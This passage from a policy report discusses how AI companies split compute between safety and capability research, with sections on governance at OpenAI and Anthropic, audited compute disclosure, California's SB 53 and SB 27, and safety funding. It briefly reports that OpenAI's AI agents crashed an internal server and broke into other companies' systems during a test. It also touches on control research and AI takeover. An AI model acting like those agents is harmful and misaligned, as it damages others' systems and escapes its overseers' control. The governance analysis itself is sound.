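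The July accident tested this arrangement. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its tests three days later. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone told the committee before the break-in. If the committee wasn't told about the crashed server, it probably wouldn't be told about a rejected request for chips either, so it would need regular figures on safety compute and someone with the time to read them.

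OpenAI's written safety rules show how a voluntary promise can be stronger than a legally enforceable one. Its Preparedness Framework calls for stopping further development when a model reaches a "critical" level of certain dangerous abilities. In May 2026, OpenAI also published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. California can penalize breaches of this second framework, but it leaves out the commitment to stop. A company writing a compute reserve into its rules would face the same temptation to promise more in the unenforceable document.

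### What binds Anthropic's leaders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors' duty is looser. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A director could defend moving chips from safety research to serving customers as a reasonable balance. That defense would be hard to disprove in court, particularly since revenue also pays for research.

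Anthropic's more unusual safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how this power was to grow in stages, from one of five directors to three.

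The right to appoint most of a company's directors may not give control of its board if a seat is left empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that in early October 2026, before the company went public, the Trust was entitled to fill four of seven seats but had filled only three. The other three directors could not be outvoted by the Trust's directors, because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the tie-breaking vote.

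The founders also have considerable power. When Anthropic went public, they received a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, though it doesn't let them choose the Trust's directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. The appointment of its newest trustee, the economist Ben Bernanke, fits that description. When Anthropic announced it in July 2026, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, emphasised AI's effects on workers and economies.

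The Trust can still help a safety team. Its trustees don't lose money when a launch is late, and they can replace directors who neglect safety research. But Anthropic has divided its compute in daily meetings, and replacing a director to get a research team's chips back would be very slow. The Trust could do more if it received the allocation figures every quarter and had to approve any cut below the minimum.

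Anthropic's public benefit report, which the company plans to publish every year, is a natural place for those figures. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress toward five aims, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with a commentary by the Trust. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". An annual report can embarrass managers who moved chips away from safety, though it may appear months after a model has gone on sale. It would be more useful if the company gave the minimum it had promised beside the amount it delivered, and an outside auditor checked both.

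Anthropic has designed a commitment that grows with the company, but it reserves nothing for the company's own safety teams. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that Anthropic would put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public good, if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Committing a fixed share avoids the flaw in OpenAI's pledge, although the additions are optional. Anthropic keeps safety and interpretability research in its main business because the work also has commercial value, so that research remains part of the ordinary budget.

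### The promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development alone if necessary. It has argued that pausing alone would mostly change which company leads. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the October share filing, where Anthropic accepts outside evaluators on its own but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

Anthropic's reason applies much more strongly to a pause than to a research budget. A company that paused for six months could lose its lead, whereas doubling a 6% safety share would delay other research by only about 11 days in Gan's model. A company can therefore refuse to pause alone and still keep a modest reserve of chips for safety research, whatever its rivals do.

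Anthropic had written its own promise and could rewrite it when it became inconvenient, as could the other companies that the Future of Life Institute's panel criticised. Any allocation, however small, carries the same risk. If the executives who set a reserve can also abolish it, the reserve will be weakest just before a launch, when they most want the chips. It would help if the company agreed that any reduction takes effect only two quarters after it publishes the decision and its reasons. Leaders could still change their minds, but the chips would come too late for the product they were about to release.

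### Answering to shareholders

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Dario Amodei said on the day that "an obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly (carried by ABC News as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests a more specific test of whether the authority to pause a release would still hold after a missed revenue target.

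The same question applies to research chips, which a company could be tempted to divert to customers when revenue falls short. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, so a 1% shortfall would be about $170 million. Assuming an extra dollar of compute for customers brings in $4, the company could close that gap by moving about $43 million of compute away from safety research, roughly a tenth of what that research may have used in the quarter. The harm to safety might not show for a year.

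Outside shareholders can't order such a transfer, because the founders hold most of the general votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help protect the founders from outside pressure. Investors can still sell their shares, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* noted that the company's public-benefit duties might lead some of them to value the stock less. The founders' votes can't prevent the share price from falling, which would make it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

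The firing of Altman in 2023 shows how such pressure can defeat formal authority. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss him as chief executive. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. OpenAI had no public shareholders at the time. Staff who own valuable shares have a financial reason to side with a chief executive who promises growth, though employees can also defend a safety budget, as Leike tried to do.

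Going public could make an allocation firmer in one respect, because investors can sue a company that misleads them about how it uses its resources. That helps only if the company has described the allocation to them precisely. OpenAI is reportedly planning its own share sale for 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm beforehand that the Safety and Security Committee will keep its contractual rights. The sale would also be a good time for OpenAI to state a minimum for safety research and who may reduce it, before public shareholders start counting on the chips for revenue.

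## Reporting, checking and requiring the split

When a company promises its safety teams a share of its compute, outsiders usually can't tell whether it has kept the promise. Anthropic's 6% estimate covers a single week, and what the public knows about the compute OpenAI's Superalignment team received comes mostly from anonymous insiders. An outside check would make it harder for companies to break such promises without being noticed. Governments could go further and require companies to divide their compute in a particular way.

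### From a log entry to a published report

The AI Futures Project has a name for the audited compute reports it wants from companies: verified compute allocation disclosure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that nearly every limit on AI development short of switching off the chips would need such a system. Larsen and Dean then described how it could work:

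1. **Log every job.** The company records each job's chip-hours, who ran it, when, and on what kind of chip. For a research job, the log also points to the code, the data and any other jobs or AI agents it started. For customer requests, it records the model, the amount of text and whether the company will train on it.
2. **Convert the chips to one unit.** The company converts all chip-hours, on old and new chips alike, into hours on one standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100.
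3. **Classify the jobs.** AI classifiers and human reviewers separate capability research, under Larsen and Dean's strict definition, from everything else.
4. **Estimate idle time.** This covers spare chips, breakdowns and new racks that are not yet running.
5. **Publish the split.** The report might come out every two weeks. It gives the method, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 of the research projects that the company didn't count as capability research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute.
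6. **Audit the report.** An outside auditor checks it against the company's records.

Suppose an interpretability team uses 100 new chips for 96 hours, or 9,600 chip-hours, and each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s. The job then counts as 24,000 H100-hours. If the company used 240 million H100-hours in those two weeks, the job adds 0.01 percentage points to the share of whichever category it falls into.

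The random sample is a low-effort way to discourage false labels on large projects. A project that uses 5% of the sampled compute has about a 79% chance of appearing among 30 random draws. One that uses 1% has a 26% chance of appearing in a single report but an 84% chance of appearing in at least one of six reports. Readers would still need an honest description to recognise a mislabelled project.

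The next table shows the full split for Larsen and Dean's invented company, before and after it moves compute away from capability research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Misuse classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They also count customer requests that the company later trains on towards capability, which brings the capability total to 66% before and 20% after.

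Other research, which is mostly safety research, grows from about 6% of research compute to about 37%, slightly more than the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for. But most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers, whose share of total compute rises by 32 percentage points, compared with 7 for other research. A government that mainly wanted to expand safety research would have to say so in the rule, because a company could comply with a limit on capability research by selling the freed compute to customers.

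### What an audit can establish

Lifland divides the auditor's task into two parts: checking that the compute the auditor can see matches the report, and checking that the company isn't using compute the auditor can't see. The main weak points are therefore misclassified work and unseen compute. Larsen and Dean recommend that each report explicitly state that there is neither, so that a company hiding either one would have to make a false statement.

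Larsen and Dean don't think their basic procedure is reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit on capability research would give companies a strong reason to get around it. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but nobody has yet built such a system. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are "not very confident in any given detail".

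An error of 6% matters much more for some rules than for others. If the 6% is a share of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might be using 21%, which is still far below the 64% in the example. But the same error is larger than the 4% that the invented company used for other research at the start, so the audit couldn't show whether that research had doubled or disappeared.

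If the company has listed the projects its safety allocation covers, the auditor can look up those projects' jobs in the log and confirm their chip-hours without classifying the other jobs.

Some independent research supports the idea that auditors could catch evasion. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, studied whether cloud companies could detect developers who rearrange their computing jobs to avoid regulation, and concluded that they probably could. Penalties would also help. Larsen and Dean suggest putting the report in a company's legally required safety framework at first, and later in its financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They expect that the chief executive and board would then check the figures carefully themselves.

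Reports on computing power should also include figures on staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track how researchers divide their time and how much research spending goes to capital rather than labour. Reporting researchers' time alongside chip-hours would show whether a company had kept its safety compute but moved the people who used it to other work.

### Evaluators inside the company

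An auditor can use a log to confirm that a computing job ran, but the log may not show that a safety team stopped asking for chips because managers kept refusing. Someone who works inside the company is more likely to find that out.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that they had begun work by the end of November. Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026) quotes a post in which Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too.

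Evaluators could ask to see refused requests for compute, compare waiting times for safety and capability jobs, and interview researchers privately. But a company can narrow or end a voluntary arrangement. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei comparing outside monitors to bank regulators, because bank regulators have an effect only when the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who found that a safety team had received half its promised chips could report the shortfall but couldn't fine anyone.

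Evaluators may also be lenient if they depend on the company for their next contract. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for laws requiring developers to hire qualified independent evaluators. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the evaluators would not be allowed to have financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them would keep companies from choosing the most lenient one. The same arrangement would suit auditors of compute reports.

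### What California's SB 53 requires

California passed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from AI, in September 2025. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, such a company must:

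- publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

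The law also protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't require companies to devote a set share of their money, staff or compute to safety research, or to report how they divide these resources.

A company could still use SB 53 to strengthen its own allocation by writing a minimum share of compute for safety into its framework. Failing to provide that compute would then break the law. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The company could also remove the minimum if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

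The law's reporting duties also have gaps. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a technology policy think tank, concludes that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours and send the government confidential summaries of risks from internal use. Officials would then know more about dangers inside a company, but not how much compute its safety teams received.

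### Five ways to require a split

Governments could influence how AI companies divide their resources by setting a minimum for safety, limiting capability research, acting only when a danger appears, taxing chips, or regulating the risks directly.

| Requirement | Who pays | What someone must check | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety share | The company, and whichever other work loses compute | Whether the safety compute went to real safety research | The company fills the quota with weak projects |
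| Cap on capability research | The company, and customers who wait longer for better models | All the company's compute and how it was used | Some capability research escapes the count |
| Conditional reallocation | The company, or taxpayers if the government offers subsidies | Whether AI has crossed a danger threshold, and then the split | The threshold takes effect too late |
| Tax on chips | Chip buyers and their customers | Chip sales and the use of the money | Companies cut their own safety spending in response |
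| Amodei's outline | Companies, customers whose models arrive later, and taxpayers who fund the agencies | Risk assessments, test results and which models do AI research | Officials misjudge a risk, or act too slowly |

#### A minimum safety share

A required minimum share for safety helps safety teams most directly, but somebody has to decide what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests avoiding most disputes over this by requiring publication. Under its proposed 25% minimum, a company would have to publish all the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. The company would then have little reason to use that compute for valuable capability research, because its rivals could read the results.

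The exceptions would need care because some important safety work, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, could be dangerous to publish in full. Auditors would have to examine that work privately, relying on some of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

A minimum for safety research also lets the company choose which other work loses chips, unless the law adds a second rule, such as the AI Futures Project's minimum for serving customers.

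#### A cap on capability research

Under a cap, by contrast, a company may use no more than a fixed percentage of its compute to make AI stronger. It can use the rest for customers, safety research or anything else the rule permits. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that time to prepare a more lasting policy.

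A simple formula shows why such a severe cap might delay progress by only a year. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) models the speed of progress in AI software as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If a company cut capability research from 64% of its compute to 15%, that research would have about 23% of its former compute. With the same amount of labour, progress would continue at 0.23^0.45, or about 52%, of its former speed, so a milestone 12 months away would take about 23 months.

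This calculation probably understates the effect of a cap, because AI agents now do much of the research labour and run on the same limited compute. But a company's total compute keeps growing, so 15% of it will support more research each year. Tadepalli also offers evidence that limiting compute would matter. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but Tadepalli estimates AI's share at below 50% after allowing for the extra research compute the company would have had reason to add.

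On 8 December 2026 California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier AI research and development. The cap would start in April 2027 and apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on such work. From July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could also set a minimum amount of compute for safety. SB 27 would therefore let the state require a safety share, which SB 53 does not, though the state might never do so.

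In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support the bill but find serious problems with it. The bill doesn't yet say what the cap would be. Companies would have to publish how they divide their computing power, but independent checks would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Each developer could choose how to measure its own computing power, which would make companies hard to compare. The bill also exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and better algorithms are making models below that threshold more capable.

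#### Conditional reallocation

IFP doesn't want to slow AI research unless particular dangers appear. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI research. IFP replied that "pacing" could mean many things and proposed a narrower policy. Experts would set thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff into serving customers, new applications, safety research or defences against AI-enabled harm.

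This avoids slowing AI development if the danger never arrives. But the government would need reliable measurements of what the models can do and how the company uses its compute, and it would have to act quickly. IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have to decide if AI kept improving exponentially. A company that began moving staff only after crossing the threshold might need months to turn them into a useful safety team, so the plan works best if the company already has a good one.

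IFP wants companies to voluntarily publish how they divide their compute, and would legally require only information about risk management. This makes its plan easier to accept, but weakens the evidence for deciding when to use the plan and whether a company has complied.

It also recommends letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, subsidise compute for companies' safety teams. The minimum budget it proposes for the whole centre is $84 million a year, about what Anthropic is estimated to spend on safety compute in three weeks. A subsidy from that budget could pay for a few neglected projects, but it couldn't change the overall split at a large company.

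#### A tax on chips

A tax on AI chips could raise far more. Assuming half of the largest cloud companies' nearly $700 billion of capital spending in 2026 went on AI chips, a 1% tax on that half would raise about $3.5 billion a year, roughly twice what Anthropic would spend on safety compute in a year at its estimated rate in the third quarter of 2026.

Because the tax would apply to every chip, the government could collect it without deciding which of a company's projects are safety research. It would need only sales records, and IFP already recommends that the US government track sales of American chips. Officials would face the difficult job of classifying research later, when they decide which research to fund.

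A 1% tax would barely slow capability research, so its value would depend almost entirely on the research it paid for. If the money went to researchers outside the companies, they would still need access to unreleased models. Grants to company teams would solve that problem, but a company might then cut its own safety budget and leave the total unchanged. The government could reduce this risk by requiring each company to maintain its previous spending, though it would need a compute report to check.

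#### Amodei's legislative outline

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published five principles for a law on frontier AI, which Stanton (2026) summarises in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside groups test the models, and the government can block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
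3. Companies admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

None of these sets a minimum for safety research. The outline could still increase that research, because a company that couldn't show its model was safe enough might have to wait until it could. But the company would choose how much to spend, and if officials accepted weak evidence, it could pass every assessment with a small safety budget.

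Amodei's suggested speed limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help develop later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

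Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period. If it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland would expect delays of about two and four weeks. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Lifland estimates that such a delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company keeps running experiments in the meantime and can apply what it has learned as soon as training starts. A safety team can use the extra weeks only if it receives compute during them.

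Lifland and Amodei disagree about caps. Amodei prefers to block models that become too capable without matching improvements in safety, while Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to support such decisions without constant disputes. elifland and romeo consider caps about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period keeps working once AI does most of the research.

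The outline's chances in Congress are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. State laws may therefore matter more for some time. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants a federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. California could then require a safety share even if the federal law did not.

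### Losing ground to China

A rule that slows American companies could let Chinese companies catch up. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) replies that the United States' main advantage is its chips. The US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but its research lead is only a few months and could vanish if China stole the models or the methods behind them. Slower development would give American companies time to improve their security.

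Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally capable AI. The American company could give up some of that speed and still keep pace. Slowing down might also lose less time than it seems, because accidents have already forced OpenAI to pause work and cancel a release, which set it back by weeks or months.

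How far this argument goes depends on the rule. Suppose the Chinese company has 100 units of compute and the American company 350, and both start with 64% in capability research and 4% in safety. The next table assumes that the Chinese company changes nothing:

| Rule for the American company | Its capability research | The Chinese company's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 224 units | 64 units |
| 25% for safety, all taken from capability research | about 150 units | 64 units |
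| 20% cap on capability research | 70 units | 64 units |
| 15% cap on capability research | about 53 units | 64 units |

The American company keeps a large advantage under a 25% minimum safety share but loses its advantage in research compute once a cap falls below about 18%. Parrack's reply is therefore much stronger for a safety minimum than for a 15% cap. A capped company might still stay ahead for a while because of its existing lead. It would also have far more compute for customers, who might include the military.

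The estimate of 3.5 compares single companies, but Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its chips or export controls failed. Amodei would pair domestic rules with tighter controls on chips and on China's access to foreign data centres. The AI Futures Project says slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy. But Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, much longer than any American lead would last, and would need an agreement with China.

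### Rules that favour the companies that propose them

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people have accused Anthropic of it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow down, and argues that the industry can't be trusted to regulate itself.

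Requiring a split could help the largest companies stay ahead. If every large company must limit capability research to 15% of its compute, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival can still use ten times as much compute for that research. The leader would also have more time to sell its best model before someone else produced a better one. Detailed logging and auditing would cost small companies a larger share of their revenue.

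Size thresholds protect newcomers from most of these costs. SB 27's cap applies only above $1 billion a year in frontier research spending. Anthropic's proposed rules would apply only to companies that have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A threshold doesn't protect a challenger that has just crossed it, but a legislature could phase in the rule above that point.

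Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on companies to regulate themselves, saying that one careless company could endanger everyone. The legislature can use an industry proposal without letting the industry choose the evaluators, the thresholds or the penalties. Published compute figures also make favouritism easier to spot than private judgements about risk do. The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run limit on risk would be the best rule, but accepts that such a limit would be more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government because risk assessments are so subjective.

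### Trade secrets

Companies can reasonably object that their compute logs contain valuable secrets. A competitor could learn a great deal about how to build the next model from a log that names every dataset and experiment. But only the auditor would need the log. The published report would contain just percentages, conversion ratios and descriptions of projects outside capability research.

Even from percentages, rivals might infer that a sudden rise in research compute meant a large training run had begun. The company could give the auditor figures every two weeks and publish them three months later, which would protect most short-term plans. But the delay would make it harder for outsiders to object before a release, so the auditor would need permission to alert a regulator immediately if safety compute fell below the promised minimum.

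IFP considers the commercial risk manageable. It argues that leading companies already understand most industry-wide technical measurements, and that the public interest in automated AI research outweighs the remaining concerns, except for some important breakthroughs. SB 53 offers a precedent, since it lets companies remove trade secrets from their published documents but requires them to describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

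New equipment may eventually reduce the need to trust an auditor with secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that would record network traffic in a data centre and repeat some of the computing to check what the company says it ran. It would reveal only a report in a format both sides had agreed on beforehand. This would be more useful between countries that don't trust each other than for checking a domestic safety budget, where an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement is probably enough.

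### Meeting a quota with useless work

A company can meet a minimum safety share by running large, pointless experiments. It might do this even with good intentions if the required share grew faster than its safety team. At Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, 25% of spending on compute and infrastructure would be about $2.5 billion a quarter, around six times its estimated spending on safety compute. Its researchers would struggle to find good uses for that much compute at once.

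A quota measured in chip-hours also favours projects that use a lot of compute. A team that found a way to run the same test with a tenth of the compute would reduce the company's safety share, so its managers might prefer the less efficient test. The law could avoid penalising efficiency by letting a company lend unused safety compute to outside researchers.

Publishing research makes waste easier to see because other researchers can judge whether the results were worth having. Evaluators embedded in the company can ask what decision an experiment was meant to inform. Neither publication nor embedded evaluators can make a weak research programme good, and a regulator that tried to grade every project would soon be managing the company's research.

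A cap on capability research is less vulnerable to this problem. If a company wastes the compute it can't use for capability research, it loses money but still slows down, which is the purpose of the cap. A legislature could therefore combine a cap with a low minimum for safety research, and raise the minimum only as auditors and evaluators found that companies were using the compute well.

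## What outside funders can add

AI companies have little reason to pay their critics, and auditors who depend on a company's fees have an incentive to be lenient. Foundations, governments, industry funds and investors pay for some safety research instead. They have much less money than the companies, so their choice of projects matters a lot.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds interpretability, auditing and control. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Redwood Research is funded by a $36 million grant from the foundation. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited researchers to apply for technical safety grants. The foundation also published a guide that starred its favourite topics, including tests of control methods, experiments on models that fake good behaviour, and practical uses of tools that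 look inside a model. The guide left several basic interpretability topics unstarred. Google DeepMind and Anthropic later shared this preference for practical work. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) seeks founders to start new safety initiatives on problems "that no one owns".

Schmidt Sciences, another foundation, offered grants of up to $1 million and larger ones of $1 million to more than $5 million in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026). Projects could last one to three years, and researchers anywhere in the world could apply until 17 May.

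Britain has the clearest government programme. Its AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research, is a partner in the fund. ARIA has also set aside £59 million for its own programme, Safeguarded AI, which seeks mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely.

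In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told federal agencies to start a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. The plan set no budget for this, so it is a statement of priorities and can't be counted as spending.

The industry also gives money and computing time to outsiders. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, with contributions from its members and philanthropists. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the developer Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and study.

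The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints OpenAI's directors, could become a much larger funder. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion, with no fixed timetable, for health and for protecting society from the risks of AI. But the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 non-profits to spend on community services, the arts and local journalism, with none of it for safety research.

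Investors pay for interpretability when they expect to profit from it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. Investors can support larger teams than most donors, but they will want products that sell, so Goodfire may have to choose between working on a paying customer's problem and working on a more important one.

### Adding it up without counting twice

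Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year in AI safety grants, for policy work as well as technical research. Hazell, who worked on governance and policy grants at Coefficient, expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. At its estimated rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's safety compute alone would cost about $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion a year, probably more than all the grants in the field.

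Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) puts overall spending on AI at between 100 and 1,000 times spending on safety. Manifund is a non-profit that runs a platform for funding safety projects. The range is wide because both figures are given only to the order of magnitude, hundreds of billions of dollars for AI and hundreds of millions for safety.

A more exact total is hard to produce because the same money can be listed under several funders. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, and Microsoft also contributed, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). OpenAI's gift is about a fifth of the British fund's £27 million. Adding the whole fund to OpenAI's outside giving would count that gift twice, and treating the whole fund as government money would overstate government spending. Money from ARIA and Schmidt Sciences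 could also be counted twice, because they are partners in the fund as well as funders in their own right.

Grants also cover different periods. A $36 million grant spread over three years would add $12 million to a yearly total. Computing credits are worth less than cash to a team that needs to hire. Investments in a company such as Goodfire may pay for sales staff as well as research.

### How a funder decides

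Funders find projects by assessing the proposals they receive and by looking for people to do work that nobody has proposed. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a training placement at the foundation that includes both. Trainees process proposals and help write calls for new ones. They also assess possible areas for grants by importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress more money would bring), interview outside experts, and try to interest researchers in neglected problems.

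For a project close to the companies' own work, a funder needs to know whether a company would pay for it anyway, whether it needs a frontier model, and whether the team can use the money. Even a team with an excellent record may have no good use for another million dollars. *What's wrong with grantmaking* lists questions about the team: how competent the applicants are, whether they can carry out the proposal, and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. *Our grantmaking process*, which sets out a safety fund's criteria, considers what extra money would achieve as well as how good the existing work is.

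An invented example shows how the answers combine. Each proposal costs $1 million, and the last column multiplies the three before it:

| Proposal | Value if it succeeds | Chance nobody else would pay | Chance of success | Value added by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor that stops office agents deleting files | 10 | 10% | 80% | 0.8 |
| An audit of an unreleased model, with no access agreed | 10 | 90% | 10% | 0.9 |
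| The same audit, with access agreed | 10 | 90% | 50% | 4.5 |
| Practice models with planted faults, made from a public model | 6 | 80% | 60% | 2.9 |

The monitor is the most likely to work, but customers want it, so a company would probably build it without a grant. The audit is worth five times as much once the company has agreed to give the auditors access to its model. A funder might therefore do more good by spending a month negotiating that access than by doubling the auditors' budget.

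A grant can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed. *Our grantmaking process* compares its approach to venture capital, where a few successes pay for many failures. It also counts what a funder learns from a grant as part of the grant's value. A failed $50,000 experiment may be worth the money if it prevents a $5 million failure.

Funders disagree most about how valuable each kind of work is. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, by someone who gives out a private donor's money, mostly opposes funding interpretability because it may help companies build dangerous models before it helps anyone make those models safe. The same funder thinks tests of models already get far too much money, and that many of the best cheap projects go unfunded while large sums go to prestigious ones. These are minority views, but they are a reason to have several funders, because if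 one foundation makes nearly all the grants, useful work that it undervalues will get little outside funding.

### The Alignment Project, from call to result

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The official call, *The Alignment Project*, offered computing resources and grants, typically of £50,000 to £1 million. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the computing resources included up to £5 million in cloud credits and that private investors would offer venture capital. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* gives the closing date for applications as 10 September, six weeks after the launch.

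The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers both control research, which aims to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and research on how to design systems that don't try in the first place.

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*. By 20 February 2026 it had grown to over £27 million and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries, including work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computing. About one application in 13 succeeded, and the average grant was roughly £450,000.

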